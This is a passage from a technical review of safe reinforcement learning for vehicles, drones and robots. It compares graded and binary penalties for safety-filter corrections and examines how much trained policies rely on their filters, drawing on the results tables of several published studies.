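| Standard | 0.01 per violation | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Standard | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Standard | 1 per violation | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filtered | 0.1 × squared correction | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filtered | 1 × squared correction | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
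| Filtered | 10 × squared correction | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filtered | 100 × squared correction | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The penalty weight greatly affected how well the policies flew without the filter. At weights of 0.1 and 1 they could hardly fly the course, with returns of 11 and 31. At weights of 10 and 100 they scored 211 and 202, almost exactly the same as with the filter on. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return by only 1.6%, well within the variation between test flights. If the filter might be off at any point, the larger weight is the better choice here.

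Once the researchers removed the filter, all of the policies broke the safety limits in flight, even those that earned a good return. Policies trained with larger penalties broke the limits less often.

Violations during training stayed between 0.22% and 0.23% of steps across the whole range of penalty weights, so the drop from 67–83% was due mainly to the filter and the safe starts, and very little to the penalty. The few remaining violations came from the filter's soft limits.

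This sweep does not show that graded penalties work better than constant ones, because the standard and filtered policies also differed in whether a filter was on, where the episodes started and what triggered the penalty. The constant penalty applied only after the drone had broken a limit, while the graded one applied as soon as the filter made a correction. A clean test would keep the filter and the safe starts and replace the squared-correction penalty with a fixed penalty for each correction. The best filtered policy also scored only 2% more than the best standard one, a gap much smaller than the spread of either result.

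The real-drone experiment has the same limitation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies in a more detailed simulation and then flew each five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The task was to fly a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum return was 375.

| Training | Penalty | Return on the real drone | Changes in commands | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
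| Standard | None | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Standard | 1 per violation | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filtered | 0.1 × squared correction | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filtered | 1 × squared correction | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filtered | 10 × squared correction | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The constant penalty did surprisingly well, raising the return by 48 points over no penalty without any filter during training. The best filtered policy scored 4.4 points (1.4%) higher, but its commands varied 39% more. With a weight of 10, the commands were nearly as smooth as with the constant penalty, but the return was lower. None of the three filtered policies beat the constant penalty on both measures. Markgraf and colleagues cite these flights as confirming that proportional penalties outperform constant ones, but the comparison can't establish this because the policies with the constant penalty were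 also trained without the filter.

Unlike in the first simulation, training violations fell from 11.9% to 2.7% as the correction weight rose, although they varied a lot between runs. The filter again had soft limits, and the training added noise and varied the simulated dynamics, so more violations got through. When a filter lets some violations through, a penalty may also add some safety by keeping the policy's proposed actions away from the limit.

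### Constant penalties behind a filter

Krasowski and colleagues compared a constant penalty with no penalty while keeping the filter the same. The penalty did better on average, but results differed greatly between algorithms. The next table gives the quadrotor results, measured after training, for the filter that substitutes the nearest safe action. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the last two columns give the share of steps on which the filter intervened.

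| Algorithm | Actions | Reward, no penalty | Reward, constant penalty | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Fixed list | −0.09 | −0.05 | 12% | 0% |
| PPO | Fixed list | −0.34 | −0.24 | 46% | 2% |
| PPO | Continuous | −0.31 | −0.33 | 47% | 44% |
| TD3 | Continuous | −0.25 | −0.22 | 26% | 26% |
| Soft actor-critic | Continuous | −0.20 | −0.19 | 52% | 49% |

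The constant penalty almost eliminated interventions when the policy chose from a fixed list of actions, but made little difference when the actions were continuous. This fits the argument about direction, because with a short list the algorithm can try each action and learn which ones carry a penalty, without needing a slope to follow.

Other results from the same benchmark weaken that explanation. When the filter replaced unsafe actions with a fail-safe controller's actions, the constant penalty cut interventions from 27% to 8% for continuous PPO and from 17% to 4% for soft actor-critic. The reward improved for soft actor-critic but fell slightly for PPO. So a constant penalty can work with continuous actions, at least with some filters. On the benchmark's other task, balancing a pendulum, most policies learned to avoid interventions with or without a penalty, which left little for any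 penalty to improve.

Krasowski and colleagues did not compare the constant penalty with a graded one, but the electricity study mentioned in the previous section did (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, Markgraf and Althoff, 2023). In that study, households adjust their electricity use as prices change. Each household has its own learning agent, and a safety layer changes the agents' decisions as little as possible to keep them within limits.

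Markgraf and colleagues report that proportional penalties often did better in managing electricity use, but that task may suit them unusually well. If a household proposes to draw too much power, the correction is the excess, and twice the excess is in a clear sense twice the problem. In driving, the size of a correction is less closely related to what could go wrong.

### Correction size and danger

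A penalty based on the size of the filter's correction does not account for how bad a crash would be. Suppose one car is doing 20 m/s behind slower traffic, another is rolling at 2 m/s towards a post in a car park, and both propose braking 1 m/s² too gently. They receive the same penalty, even though the first car has 100 times the kinetic energy per kilogram and its crash would be far worse. If a policy network cannot get every state right, this penalty does not train it to prioritise the high-speed ones.

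Differences in penalty between states matter less for a policy that will always drive behind a reliable filter. The filter prevents both crashes, so the penalty only has to indicate how to change the proposal in each state. If acceleration is the only action and the filter picks the nearest acceptable value, a smaller correction within one state always means that the proposal was closer to the limit. Differences between states become important when the filter may fail or someone may turn it off.

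A designer can then multiply the correction by a factor that grows with speed or with the likely severity of a crash. As long as accepted proposals still incur no penalty, the argument about the best achievable return holds, so the factor can change which mistakes the policy corrects first without changing the best filtered driving. The barrier residual already includes such a factor. A designer can also weight a binary flag this way, by making its constant larger in states where a mistake would be worse.

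The correction also does not reflect how little room a borderline action leaves. Krasowski and colleagues found that moving actions to the edge of the safe range often left only a small range of safe actions at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink it quickly. A critic that predicts future penalties can partly make up for this. As future work, Krasowski and colleagues suggest having the filter pick an action a learned distance inside the limit.

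### Units and weights

Unlike a binary flag, a graded penalty depends on the units of the action. Writing acceleration in multiples of gravity instead of m/s² divides the squared correction by about 96, so a weight that worked before becomes far too small. Dividing each correction by the range of its control removes this problem (see the section on feedback signals), but the designer must still decide how large the penalty for a full-range correction should be relative to the reward for progress along the road.

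The drone study shows that the effect of a penalty weight depends on the range of the actions. In the first simulation, the policy's actions were rotor thrusts. For the real drone, they were two tilt angles, each limited to ±0.25 radians. If the proposed and executed angles both stay within those limits, the squared correction cannot exceed 0.5. A weight of 1 could then subtract at most half of the maximum reward for a step, and a weight of 10 could subtract up to five times that maximum.

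The right weight also depends on the task. Markgraf and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 2 and found that the larger ones could badly hurt performance on the pendulum when the filter was part of the environment. When they trained a separate penalty critic, only the higher weights gave stable learning and fewer interventions on their quadrotor, while a low weight worked best for steering around obstacles. A constant penalty also needs tuning, as the drone's returns at 0.1 and 1 per violation show. Comparing the two kinds of penalty is fair only if both have been tuned equally.

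### When the filter is wrong

An overcautious filter rejects some good driving actions, and a penalty then teaches the policy to avoid them. This does little extra harm while the same filter stays on, because the filter already overrides those actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative check could leave the policy with only trivial safe behaviour, such as standing at the side of the road forever. A more permissive filter, which the optimality theorem also requires, would get that car moving, but removing the penalty would not.

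The penalty matters if engineers later install a better filter, because a policy that has learned to stay well inside the old limits may keep doing so even though the new filter would accept more actions.

Occasional false alarms are a harder problem, and graded penalties can make it worse. Suppose the filter normally requires braking at 1.25 m/s², but in 1% of cases a sensor error makes it require full braking at 5 m/s². The policy cannot tell which cases are affected, so it has to make the same proposal in all of them. As before, each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration earns one point, but this time there is no exploration noise.

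With a squared penalty and a weight of 10, the best proposal is still to brake at 1.25 m/s². With a weight of 100, it rises to about 4.5 m/s², almost an emergency stop, because the penalties for rare large corrections outweigh the reward for normal driving. A constant penalty does not shrink as the proposal gets closer to full braking, so the penalty would have to exceed about 370 points before the best proposal changed.

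An unsquared penalty is much less sensitive to its weight. In this example, the best proposal stays at 1.25 m/s² for any weight below 99, and the learner still has a slope to follow when a proposal is unsafe. Another option is to cap the penalty, as *CBF-RL* does with its correction term, but then a policy that starts far outside the safe range no longer gets the sense of direction that a graded penalty is meant to provide.

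## What driving experiments found, with the filter on and off

Engineers can test a policy trained behind a filter with the filter on, which measures how well the two drive together, or with it off, which measures what the policy itself has learned. In the drone study, raising the penalty weight barely changed the flights with the filter on but greatly improved those with it off. Wang found a similar pattern in highway driving.

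### Highway driving in recorded traffic

Wang used highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German highway traffic that covers 16.5 hours and more than 45,000 km of driving. Wang cut the recordings into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds, removed one vehicle from each, and gave the policy that vehicle's starting state and destination. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Wang trained the policy with PPO on 70% of the scenarios and kept the rest for testing.

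The policy controlled the car's acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car turns). It earned 1,000 points for reaching the destination and 5 points for each metre of progress. It lost 1,000 points for hitting a vehicle or leaving the road, 200 for running out of time, and between 1 and 2.7 per step for following too closely.

Wang trained one policy without a filter and two behind the barrier filter described earlier. For one of the filtered policies, Wang also subtracted a penalty for each correction:

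$$P = 50\,\frac{|\text{yaw rate correction}|}{\text{maximum yaw rate}} + 50\,\frac{|\text{acceleration correction}|}{\text{maximum acceleration}}$$

This is an unsquared penalty on correction size, scaled by the limit of each control. At 30 m/s the car earns about 6 points of progress in each step of 0.04 seconds, and the penalty for a correction of 12% of the maximum acceleration cancels that. Penalties for corrections at the maximum would add up to the penalty for a collision after 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds.

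The filtered policies had no accidents during training, while the unfiltered policy still collided in about 5% of scenarios after its learning levelled off. The table shows the results on the test scenarios. A scenario ends when the car arrives, crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time, so the last column gives the scenarios not counted in the other columns.

| Training | Filter in test | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal | Ran out of time |
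|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Off | 3.1% | 0.7% | 83.4% | 12.9% |
| Filter, no penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Filter and penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Filter, no penalty | Off | 29.3% | 18.9% | 47.7% | 4.1% |
| Filter and penalty | Off | 4.3% | 0.3% | 90.0% | 5.4% |

With the filter on, neither filtered policy crashed, so the penalty could not improve safety further. The penalised policy reached its goal 5 percentage points less often than the other. The penalty may have caused this, but the two policies reached their goals equally often during training. Wang tested only the best model from each training run, so the gap may be specific to those two networks.

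Removing the filter had a much larger effect. The unpenalised policy crashed or left the road in nearly half the scenarios, far more often than the policy trained without a filter. The penalised policy collided in 4.3% of scenarios (about 39 of 900), compared with about 28 for the policy trained without a filter, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The penalty therefore removed most of the policy's dependence on the filter, but it didn't make the policy safer when driving without the filter than ordinary training did. Its advantages over ordinary training were that there were no crashes during training and that the policy reached the goal more often.

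Wang compared a graded penalty only with no penalty, so a fixed penalty for every correction might have reduced the policy's dependence on the filter just as well.

### Traffic that reacts to the car

Recorded vehicles don't respond when the car brakes or changes lane, so Wang also tested the policies in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles react.

| Training | Filter in test | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal | Ran out of time |
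|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Off | 0.9% | 0.04% | 88.0% | 11.1% |
| Filter, no penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| Filter and penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Filter, no penalty | Off | 4.5% | 34.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Filter and penalty | Off | 0.8% | 0.1% | 81.8% | 17.4% |

Here the penalty raised goal-reaching with the filter on from 68.8% to 82.4%, the opposite of its effect in recorded traffic. The filter-off results suggest why. Without the filter, the unpenalised policy drove off the road in a third of the scenarios, so it had probably been steering towards the edge while the filter corrected it. Repeated corrections keep a car safe but may slow its progress, and with the filter on, the unpenalised policy ran out of time in 31% of scenarios.

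The penalised policy drove almost identically with and without the filter. The policy trained without a filter reached its goal in 88.0% of scenarios, more often than either filtered policy, and crashed in just under 1%. In this test, the filter prevented a small number of crashes but also reduced the number of completed journeys, and the penalty made that reduction smaller.

### Dangers that the filter keeps out of the data

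Wang argues that a policy becomes dependent on a filter because it never experiences risky situations behind one. The reward included a 1,000-point penalty for collisions, but with the filter on, the car never collided, so the training data never included this penalty, which was the main reason to drive safely.

An earlier lane-changing planner that Wang helped to develop had the same problem, although its filter worked differently. It removed unsafe manoeuvres from the policy's list before the policy chose, so the policy had no unsafe proposals to learn from. The car had no accidents with the filter on, but collided in 23% of the highway test scenarios with it off. The policy had presumably never learned to rank the forbidden manoeuvres below the safe ones.

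*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) reports a further case in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to follow a curved road past stationary pedestrians at random positions. The filter is itself a neural network, but it is built from a barrier function instead of being trained on driving data. It changes only the steering. Its safe set keeps the car at least 4 metres from a pedestrian directly behind it and at least 7.7 metres from one straight ahead.

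Each of the three policies trained for 6,000 episodes and was then tested in 200 drives with the filter on and 200 with it off. A second round of tests shifted the pedestrians by random distances, typically a metre or two. The table gives the share of drives that ended with the car hitting a pedestrian.

| Training | Filter in test | Usual positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no filter | Off | 99.5% | 79.5% |
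| Empty road, no filter | On | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | Off | 8.5% | 34% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | On | 0% | 0% |
| Pedestrians, filter | Off | 44% | 60% |
| Pedestrians, filter | On | 0% | 0% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with it hit pedestrians five times as often as the policy trained without it. The filter-trained policy did get some safety feedback, because its reward included a term for keeping away from pedestrians. But like any reward based on the car's actual position, this term couldn't be used to tell which rejected command was worse. Ferlez and colleagues describe no penalty for the filter's corrections.

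With the filter on, the policy's training hardly mattered. Even the policy trained without pedestrians hit a pedestrian in only 0.5% of drives. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to differences between the filter's simplified vehicle model and CARLA's more detailed one.

The filter did help the policy learn the rest of the task. Over the same number of episodes, the filtered policy collected 28% more reward than the unfiltered one, apparently because fewer of its drives ended early in a collision. But the filter did not account for the kerb. By the end of training, the filtered car hit the side of the road in 30% of drives, compared with 8% for the unfiltered car, because steering away from a pedestrian often means steering towards the roadside. A correction penalty would not address this directly, since the filter accepts commands that take the car into the kerb.

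### When corrections shrink without a penalty

Wang's unpenalised policy and the filtered policy in CARLA did not stop outputting unsafe actions, though some engineers expect a policy to learn its filter's limits unaided. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) put a barrier filter on a simulated truck of 5 to 10 tonnes, and write in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* that the policy eventually stops outputting unsafe actions as training progresses.

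The truck's own reward gives a reason to doubt it too. When there is a vehicle ahead, one term of the reward is

$$w\,(0.1)^{\,\text{gap}/\text{sensor range}}$$

where $w$ is a fixed weight. The term is ten times larger at a gap of zero than at the edge of the sensor's range. Its purpose is to keep the truck close enough to discourage other drivers from cutting in, and the filter decides how close is too close. Nothing in the reward makes the policy stop short of the limit, and a policy that maximised this term would keep asking for a smaller gap than the filter allows.

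The filter's corrections can shrink without a penalty when the task itself draws the policy away from the limit. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a policy to drift a simulated car, sliding its rear wheels through a bend at around 60 km/h. Ten times a second, the policy chooses how sharply the car should turn and estimates the road's friction, and a separate controller works out the steering and drive force.

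A predictive filter checks the policy's chosen curvature by searching for a sequence of ten curvatures that starts as close as possible to that choice and keeps the car within 1.5 metres of the intended path and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the right heading. The reward penalises distance from the path and heading error, with an extra penalty beyond 1.5 metres, but has no term for the filter's corrections.

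Zhou and colleagues show three episodes, from early, middle and late in training. In the first, the filter changed the policy's curvature heavily, but the car still drifted too far from the path and the episode ended early. In the second, the corrections were smaller and the car drove for longer. In the third, the policy's choices were smoother and the filter had less to correct.

The reward probably explains much of this. The car earns the most reward on the path, in the middle of the filter's safe range, so a policy that improves at the task also needs fewer corrections. On the highway or behind a lorry, by contrast, the car could often make faster progress or keep a shorter gap by going just past the filter's limit. The early failures may also have helped, because the filter could not prevent every large error and some of the policy's bad choices still had visible consequences.

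With the filter, the planner's mean heading error was 41.7% lower and its mean distance from the path 26.0% lower than without it. Training took 19 hours and 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours and 43 minutes without it. The filter stayed on while the filtered planner drove, so these comparisons do not separate what the policy had learned from what the filter corrected. Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could drop the filter after enough training to save computing time. They did not test this, and the results from the highway and from CARLA are good reasons to do so before dropping the filter.

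### Barrier residuals as a reward for connected vehicles

A policy can also learn from a barrier condition without a filter overriding it during training. Xu and Alrifaee trained vehicles this way at a simulated intersection, using the clipped barrier residual as a penalty. This penalty scored better than penalties based on distance or time to collision. To measure how much the resulting policies would have relied on a filter, Xu and Alrifaee calculated the correction a barrier filter would have made at each step of the test, but let the vehicle carry out the policy's original action.

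| Reward | Average score | Spread across settings | Best score | Correction needed at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier residual | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the score across the settings tested. The residual reward was much less sensitive to its setting, and its best policy needed the smallest corrections. The small corrections are partly expected, because the residual reward trains the policy on the same condition that the filter would enforce. More surprisingly, the time-to-collision reward came close, with a correction of 1.9%, even though its formula contains no barrier function for the other vehicles.

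The score combines safety with traffic flow, so a higher score does not prove that a policy drives more safely. Before the deduction for discomfort, a policy that gets twelve vehicles through the intersection with four collisions gets the same score as one that gets eight through with none. The vehicles were miniature, with a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s, and they shared their positions with one another.

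Xu and Alrifaee's best settings were at the edge of the ranges they tested. The time-to-collision reward did best with the longest time threshold and the smallest road-distance threshold, so a wider search might have improved it further. The residual reward did best with its largest clipping threshold, 0.2, which is relevant to the choice between graded and binary feedback.

The clipping threshold is the size of violation at which the penalty reaches its maximum. With a threshold of 0.2, a violation of 0.04 receives a fifth of the maximum penalty and a violation of 0.1 receives half. With the smallest threshold tested, 0.04, both receive the maximum. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the penalty more like a binary flag. The score stayed positive at every threshold from 0.04 to 0.2, so the policy did not need a finely graded penalty to learn the task. But lowering the threshold also increases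 the penalty for small violations, so the results don't separate the effect of the penalty's form from the effect of its size.

### A yes-or-no penalty on the highway

An early highway study used only binary penalties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for a simulated three-lane road with up to six vehicles nearby. The policy chose from eight actions that combined speed and lane commands.

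The filter was a handwritten rule much like Ford's rule-based filter, which replaces an action when the gap is too small for the closing speed. Each replacement added two entries to the training record: the rejected action with a fixed penalty and no next state, and the replacement action with the reward it earned.

The algorithm normally values an action at its reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, but when a rejected action's record leaves out the next state, the value is just the fixed penalty. The policy's later driving cannot change that value, so a rejected action cannot look good because the filter rescued the car. Every rejected action also has the same value, however dangerous it was.

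Baheri and colleagues kept the rejected actions in a separate store and drew half of every training batch from it. As a policy improves, it triggers fewer flags, so a random sample of recent driving would contain almost none. Drawing from the store lets the learner keep training on unsafe examples even when they become rare.

They then added a second check, a neural network that predicted the next several states from the recent driving history. If any predicted state broke the gap rule, the learner received another fixed penalty, even though the current action had passed. In effect, this raised the binary flag earlier. The policy trained with both checks earned more reward during training and had significantly fewer collisions in 3,000 test drives than the policy trained with the rule alone.

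Some collisions remained, and they became more common in heavier traffic, because the rule did not guarantee safety against every move by another driver. The experiment shows that extra binary feedback can make a driving policy safer. The short list of actions may have helped, as it seemed to in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor tests. The driving experiment does not show whether penalties that grew with the predicted danger would have worked better.

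None of the driving studies described here compares graded penalties with binary unsafe flags. Wang tested a graded penalty against no penalty, Xu and Alrifaee tested three graded rewards against one another, and Baheri and colleagues added one fixed penalty to another. A direct test would train the same policy behind the same filter with each kind of penalty, and tune both equally well. Wang's set-up would suit this test because its filter already calculates the corrections and its policies performed very differently with the filter off.

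### Training a policy to drive without its filter

If graded feedback can remove most of a policy's dependence on its filter, engineers might hope to drop the filter after training. *CBF-RL* tries this with robots, training a policy with a barrier filter and the graded rewards described earlier, then running the policy alone. It does so partly because noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on a walking robot.

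The clearest figures come from a simple simulation in which a disc-shaped robot must reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rate across 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on in test | Filter off in test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

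As on the highway, a policy trained behind a filter with no feedback did worse without the filter than one with no safety training. The graded rewards fixed this almost entirely by themselves. Adding the filter during training raised the filter-off success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference too small to mean much in 1,000 trials. When random disturbances with a typical size of up to 20% of top speed affected the robot's motion, training with both the filter and the rewards gave a success rate of 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the rewards alone.

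Even the best policy still needed its filter, though it had learned a good deal from it. With the filter off, the policy failed in 7.3% of layouts, about seven times the 1.0% rate with the filter on.

*CBF-RL* also includes tests on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The policy trained in simulation and then controlled the robot's legs with no filter. It walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk straight into them, and it climbed stairs without using a camera. On stairs 30 cm high, a policy trained without the filter or the safety rewards caught its feet on the steps and stumbled, while the *CBF-RL* policy got up and down. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations, and because the comparison policy lacked both the filter and the rewards, they do not show which of the two made the difference.

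The method did much worse in crowded scenes. Gadipudi and colleagues tested its rewards on small teams of simulated robots that had to cross to the opposite side of an arena. The table shows results without a filter for robots that have momentum and can sense only what is nearby. The last column shows the method Gadipudi and colleagues propose, which combines learning from executed actions with imitation of the filter.

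| Scene | *CBF-RL* rewards: collisions / goals reached | Proposed method: collisions / goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 2.7% / 99.0% | 0% / 100% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 22.7% / 99.3% | 0% / 100% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 44.0% / 11.4% | 0% / 93.4% |

In the most crowded scene, robots trained with the *CBF-RL* rewards reached at most 13% of their goals even with the filter switched back on, so dependence on the filter cannot explain the low success rate. The policy had learned to avoid the barriers so thoroughly that it seldom crossed the arena. A car merging into dense traffic could have the same problem.

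The comparison may underestimate *CBF-RL*. Gadipudi and colleagues reimplemented its rewards with soft actor-critic, whereas the original used PPO. They tried three penalty weights, with one training run each, and kept the largest because it led to the fewest collisions. A policy trained with a smaller weight might have reached more goals.

In Gadipudi and colleagues' own method, the policy receives a penalty and also learns to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states. They call this second step filter distillation. In each of these states, a simple controller proposes an action toward the goal, and the filter corrects it.

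They also prove that small imitation errors do not build up over time, at least for robots that can set their velocity directly. Let $\nu_t$ be the amount by which the policy's action breaks the barrier condition at step $t$, and let $\gamma$ be the constant in that condition. Then

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t$$

If the violation never exceeds some value $\bar\nu$, a robot that starts in the safe set always has $h \ge -\bar\nu/\gamma$. At that lowest value, the recovery the barrier condition requires exactly offsets the policy's error. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 3 per second and the safe set left a 7.5 cm margin around each obstacle. The policy could therefore exceed the permitted closing speed by up to 0.225 m/s indefinitely without touching an obstacle.

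The guarantee is weaker for robots with momentum, which are more like cars. For these robots, the error from updating commands in steps can use up nearly the whole safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests. With local sensing, their policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes across both kinds of robot. That is a strong result for a policy with no filter, although a policy with a true collision rate of one in 600 would still have no collisions in that many episodes about one time in 20.

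Most of the reduction in collisions came from imitating the filter. In the most crowded scene, soft actor-critic collided in almost every episode without the imitation step and in none with it. A policy trained by imitation without any reward signal also had no collisions.

Gadipudi and colleagues then flew the policies on teams of three and five small quadrotors with no filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In the other, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles, and the policy's commands steered them into each other.

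## Adapting to new roads, traffic and vehicles

Most driving results so far come from tests that resembled the training. Wang's move from recorded to interactive traffic was an exception, and it reversed the effect of the correction penalty on how often the car reached its goal. When conditions change, the policy may need to learn again, and the filter may need a new model or a wider margin. The filter's feedback can help the policy only if the filter suits the new conditions.

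### What changes and what can adapt

| Change | Example | What the filter needs | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road shape | A narrower lane or a sharper bend | The new road edges | Different steering |
| Other drivers | Shorter gaps or harder braking | A new assumption about their worst behaviour | Earlier braking |
| Vehicle dynamics | A heavy load, worn tyres or a wet surface | A new model of the car's motion | Commands that suit the car's new response |

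Engineers can update a filter's model, or keep the model and widen the safety margin that covers its errors. A margin is quicker to change because it may be a single number. One of the racing experiments in the next section similarly adapts a threshold for the car's heading.

The policy adapts to new roads, traffic or vehicles only if engineers let it keep learning there. If they freeze it, the filter may correct the same mistake indefinitely.

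### Corrections before collisions

Suppose a policy trained in light traffic has learned to hold its speed at 20 m/s when the leader is 27.5 metres ahead and travelling at 15 m/s. In denser traffic the gaps are shorter, but the policy still proposes holding its speed. The table uses the barrier filter from the earlier example, which assumes that the leader may brake fully.

| Gap (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Binary flag | Correction size (m/s²) |
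|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5 | −1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 20 | −3.125 | 1 | 3.125 |
| 17.5 | −5 | 1 | 5 |

The override prevents a collision in every row, so the policy would learn nothing from a collision penalty. The flag and the correction both show that something has changed, but only the correction keeps growing as the gaps shrink.

The flag is useful only if some proposals pass, as in the earlier calculation with exploration noise, and a trained policy usually explores less. If its accelerations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², about one proposal in five billion would pass at a gap of 22.5 metres. If the change were milder, with the limit only 0.1 m/s² below the policy's average proposal, about 31% would pass.

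This is a prediction from the calculation, and none of the studies in this section tests it. A suitable experiment would move trained policies to new conditions with a working filter in place, let them continue learning from either a binary flag or a graded penalty, and measure how quickly the filter's interventions declined.

### When the filter's model is out of date

Suppose rain reduces the maximum braking of both vehicles from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s². At a gap of 22.5 metres, the spare distance $h$ falls from 5 metres to about 0.6 metres. A filter with the correct model would require the car to brake at 3.6 m/s² or harder, but a filter that still uses the dry-road limit accepts braking at 1.25 m/s² and reports a correction of zero.

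The opposite error occurs if the road dries and the filter keeps its wet-road model. A policy that brakes at 1.25 m/s², which is now acceptable, receives a correction of about 2.4 m/s². A binary flag would also be wrong in both cases, but the graded penalty misstates the severity as well and pushes the learner towards the wrong limit. The learner cannot tell from the penalty's value that the model is out of date.

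Updating the filter during training also causes a problem for algorithms that reuse old records. After a switch from the dry-road model to the wet-road one, the same proposal in the same state has no penalty in the old records and a large one in the new records. Recalculating the penalty is not enough, because the next state in the old record followed from braking at 1.25 m/s², whereas the new filter would have made the car brake at 3.6 m/s².

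*FAITH*, the robot method that uses no safety penalty, avoids part of this problem by training its task policy only on fresh data and holding the filter fixed during each policy update. But it trains the filter on a large store of past experience so that the filter doesn't forget dangerous situations. If the robot's dynamics changed, much of that experience would reflect the old dynamics.

### Filters that carry over to new roads

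A new road shape is often the easiest change for a filter to handle, because the filter can take the new edges from a map or sensors. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, represent each road edge as a chain of short straight lines. A barrier function needs a distance that varies smoothly, but the direction of the shortest path to such a chain can change abruptly where two lines meet. Xu et al. therefore use a "pseudo-distance", measured at right angles to a direction that turns gradually along each line.

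The filter covers the car with three circles and requires each circle to stay inside both road edges, which gives six barrier conditions. A quadratic programme then finds the action closest to the policy's that meets all six. It weights changes in acceleration 30 times as heavily as changes in steering rate, so it tends to change the steering rather than the acceleration.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated miniature car with a deliberately undertrained policy. The four road layouts included a highway interchange in Hesse, Germany, and an invented intersection with winding lanes. In five 30-second runs per layout, the car never hit the road edge with the filter on, compared with averages of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 hits per run on the four layouts without it.

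This result concerns the filter. Xu and colleagues attached it only after training, so the policy learned nothing from the corrections.

The test also favoured the filter by letting the car accelerate or brake at up to 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity and far more than road tyres allow. Xu and colleagues note that an abrupt narrowing of the road could leave the quadratic programme with no solution, especially when the car's limits are tight. The filter also does not account for other vehicles.

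Handwritten traffic rules can carry over to new roads as well. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023) trained a lane-changing policy on highD, the German highway data that Wang used. The policy can keep its lane, move left or move right, and logical rules remove whichever of these choices are unsafe. Separate rules control the speed. Sharifi and colleagues report that the method learned faster than ordinary deep reinforcement learning and generalised better to new driving scenarios.

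The rules remained active during testing, so the claim applies to the policy and the rules together. A rule based on the distance to nearby vehicles works on any similar highway, even if the policy has learned nothing that transfers to that highway.

The learner also receives no flag or penalty for the actions the rules remove. Sharifi and colleagues store only permitted actions, but their algorithm estimates the value of the next state using the best predicted value among all three actions. That value may belong to a forbidden action, in which case no data supports it.

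### Relearning the model, the filter and the policy

Eisele and colleagues address a different kind of novelty, in which the system enters states that its model has never seen. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. It trains seven neural networks to predict the system's motion from recorded data. Where the networks disagree, the method treats the model as unreliable.
2. It trains the filter entirely inside this learned model. Leaving the region where the model is reliable counts as a failure, just like a crash.
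3. It trains the policy behind the filter and collects 40,000 new steps of data, which make the model reliable over a larger region.

In one simulated task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track, far from the states in the initial data. The reliable region grew over successive rounds until the policy could reach the goal, with at most one failure per training run. On this task and on a simulated walking robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with.

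Dyna-SAuR also avoids mixing old and new penalties. At the start of each round, it discards the policy and the records of its penalised proposals. It keeps the record of how the system moved, because that stays valid when the filter changes.

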